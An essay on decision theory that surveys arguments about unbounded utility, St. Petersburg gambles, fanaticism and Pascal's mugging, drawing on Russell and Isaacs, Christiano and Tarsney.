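Unbounded utility can lead to choices that an agent knows she will reject when she learns more. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) describe Lin, who values every dollar equally and owns a ticket for a St. Petersburg game. Someone across town offers to swap it for a ticket for another such game, played with a different coin, plus $100. The round trip by taxi costs only $50, so she sets off. When she arrives, she learns that the other ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is still undecided, and she values it more than any finite amount, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket had won.

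According to Savage's sure-thing principle, if one act is at least as good as another no matter which of finitely many possibilities turns out to be true, then it is at least as good overall. Lin violates the version for countably many possibilities. She prefers her own ticket given any result of the other game, and she prefers the other ticket given any result of her own game, but she can't prefer each to the other overall. Russell and Isaacs think that the best arguments for Savage's principle, such as the argument that a rational person should not pay to avoid free information, support the countable version equally well.

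Paul Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) reaches a contradiction without assuming a utility function. Suppose a lottery gives you a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of one happy day, 1/8 of three days, 1/16 of nine days, and so on. Now replace each outcome with an even chance of the next prize up or nothing. If you value each day equally, every replacement is an improvement, since nothing becomes a half chance of one day, one day becomes a half chance of three, and so on.

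But the new lottery is the same as the old one. You win one day only if you had nothing and then win the even chance, so the probability is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, as before. The probability of winning 3 days is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, also as before, and the same holds for every other prize. So if improving every prize in a lottery always makes the lottery better, this lottery is better than itself.

Christiano thinks the easiest way out is to give up unbounded utility, though he adds that we may not be free to reject a statement about our own preferences. In the comments, he quotes an earlier remark that "the utility function is not up for grabs". It would be strange to conclude from a theorem that someone who loves life without limit has bounded preferences.

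A bounded utility function is enough to avoid these problems, but Russell and Isaacs show that it is not necessary. In one of their examples, Maggie's only options are staying at home, going to the park and going to the aquarium, and she prefers any chance of the aquarium, however small, to a guaranteed trip to the park. No real-valued utility function can represent her preferences, yet they satisfy the countable principle. They would violate it if they included an endless series of prospects, each at least twice as good as the one before relative to some fixed baseline. Pascal therefore cannot satisfy the principle if he values each happy day equally, since 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on happy days would form such a series.

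Another option is to keep utility unbounded but rank only gambles whose expected utilities converge. Several readers of Christiano's post pointed out that his proof requires preferences over every gamble, including those with infinite expectations. Christiano replied that, given his own uncertainty, the expected number of happy people seems to diverge as the payoff of the St. Petersburg game does. To exclude such gambles, he would therefore need a prior under which his actual choices are not among them.

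### Between fanaticism and its denial

Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* examines arguments on both sides and concludes that rationality permits a range of attitudes. He thinks the best argument for fanaticism starts from the idea that only each person's own chances matter. Suppose we can pay to hold a raffle that will create one of a thousand groups of happy people, each large enough to outweigh the cost. Paying is then worthwhile whichever group wins. Now change the raffle so that one ticket creates all thousand groups and the other 999 create nobody. Each possible person still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing. If only these chances matter, the two raffles are equally good, so we should also pay for a 1 in 1,000 chance of creating everyone. With a million groups, the argument supports paying for a one in a million chance.

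Tarsney rejects the idea that only individuals' chances matter. He imagines that a black hole will destroy the Earth in fifty years, and we can build only one of two spacecraft for a few people to escape in. The first works only if a theory that implies millions of other civilizations is true, and the second only if a theory that implies we are probably alone in the universe is true. The theories are equally likely, so nobody's own chances depend on which design we choose. He still thinks it reasonable to prefer the second, because building it makes the survival of some civilization very likely. He also reports that arguments of this type rest on premises that contradict one another in infinite cases, as Russell (2021) showed for some of these arguments in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*.

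He argues against fanaticism with a gamble much like Lin's. A fanatic can construct a St. Petersburg game that she prefers to each of its possible prizes. She will then trade away any prize she wins for a ticket to another game, even when she would have done better to keep it.

But he also thinks that nobody can consistently follow the intuition against fanaticism in every case. The usual examples compare a sure gain with a tiny chance of an enormous one. Real choices more often involve a small change in a substantial probability, as when one vote slightly raises a candidate's chance of winning. Suppose a fair coin will decide whether 10³⁰ people live or die, and a mugger can raise their chance of survival by 10⁻¹⁶ in exchange for Pascal's wallet. Under tail discounting, Pascal should pay, because neither outcome is improbable enough to ignore.

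Pascal could resist this too by always preferring a large enough sure improvement to a small enough shift in probability, whatever the stakes. Tarsney proves that this leads to preferences that go in a circle. For example, suppose Pascal would always accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of losing happy years, however many, in return for one extra happy year for certain. He holds a raffle with a thousand equally likely tickets, and ticket *k* pays 1,000 − *k* happy years. He agrees to add a year to every ticket and take a thousand years from ticket 1, which now pays nothing. He then agrees to add another year to every ticket and take a thousand from ticket 2, and so on. After a thousand steps, every ticket has gained a thousand years and lost a thousand, so he has the raffle he started with, although he preferred each version to the one before.

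A bounded utility function avoids the circle, but only because it sometimes favors small shifts in probability. If the future will probably be very good, utility is already near its limit, so saving one more life adds almost nothing. An agent with such a function may therefore prefer a tiny reduction in the risk of human extinction to saving someone for certain.

Tarsney holds that a rational agent may have any bounded utility function that increases with value, however high or low its limit. Her preferences may also be incomplete. Such an agent can follow expected value in every choice she actually faces, as long as she does not *plan* to follow it forever. In Lin's position, for instance, she must not plan to trade whatever she wins in one St. Petersburg game for a ticket to another. Like maximality, this view permits Pascal to refuse the mugger and permits his neighbor to pay.

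However, Tarsney believes that in practice we have less freedom to ignore remote possibilities, even if our utility functions are bounded. One act stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some, and he thinks we must always prefer the dominant act. We are also very unsure about the value of things we cannot affect, such as how happy past people and animals were. If that value could lie anywhere in a range of *R* units, a sure gain of one unit has only about a 1/*R* chance of lifting the world's total over any particular level. A large enough prize with probability *p* has roughly a *p* chance of doing so. With suitable assumptions about the tails of the distribution, the long shot therefore dominates when *p* is greater than about 1/*R*.

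This argument assumes that the value of the world is the sum of the values of everyone's lives. On that assumption, Tarsney thinks a donor who could save one life for about $3,500 probably ought to spend the money reducing the risk of extinction instead, although the estimates are close enough to leave some doubt. He does not think we must wear full protective equipment to work in case we carry a pathogen that could end humanity. The probabilities there are too small for the long shot to dominate.

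The same calculation applies to a mugger who promises happy days to strangers. Suppose the wallet is worth one happy day, and Pascal's uncertainty about lives he cannot affect spans ten billion lives, each of about 30,000 days. *R* is then 3 × 10¹⁴ days, and 1/*R* is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. His credence of 10⁻¹⁶ is lower, so he may refuse. If his uncertainty spans a trillion lives, 1/*R* falls to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is below his credence, and he has to hand over the wallet if the promise is large enough, however low the limit on his utility.
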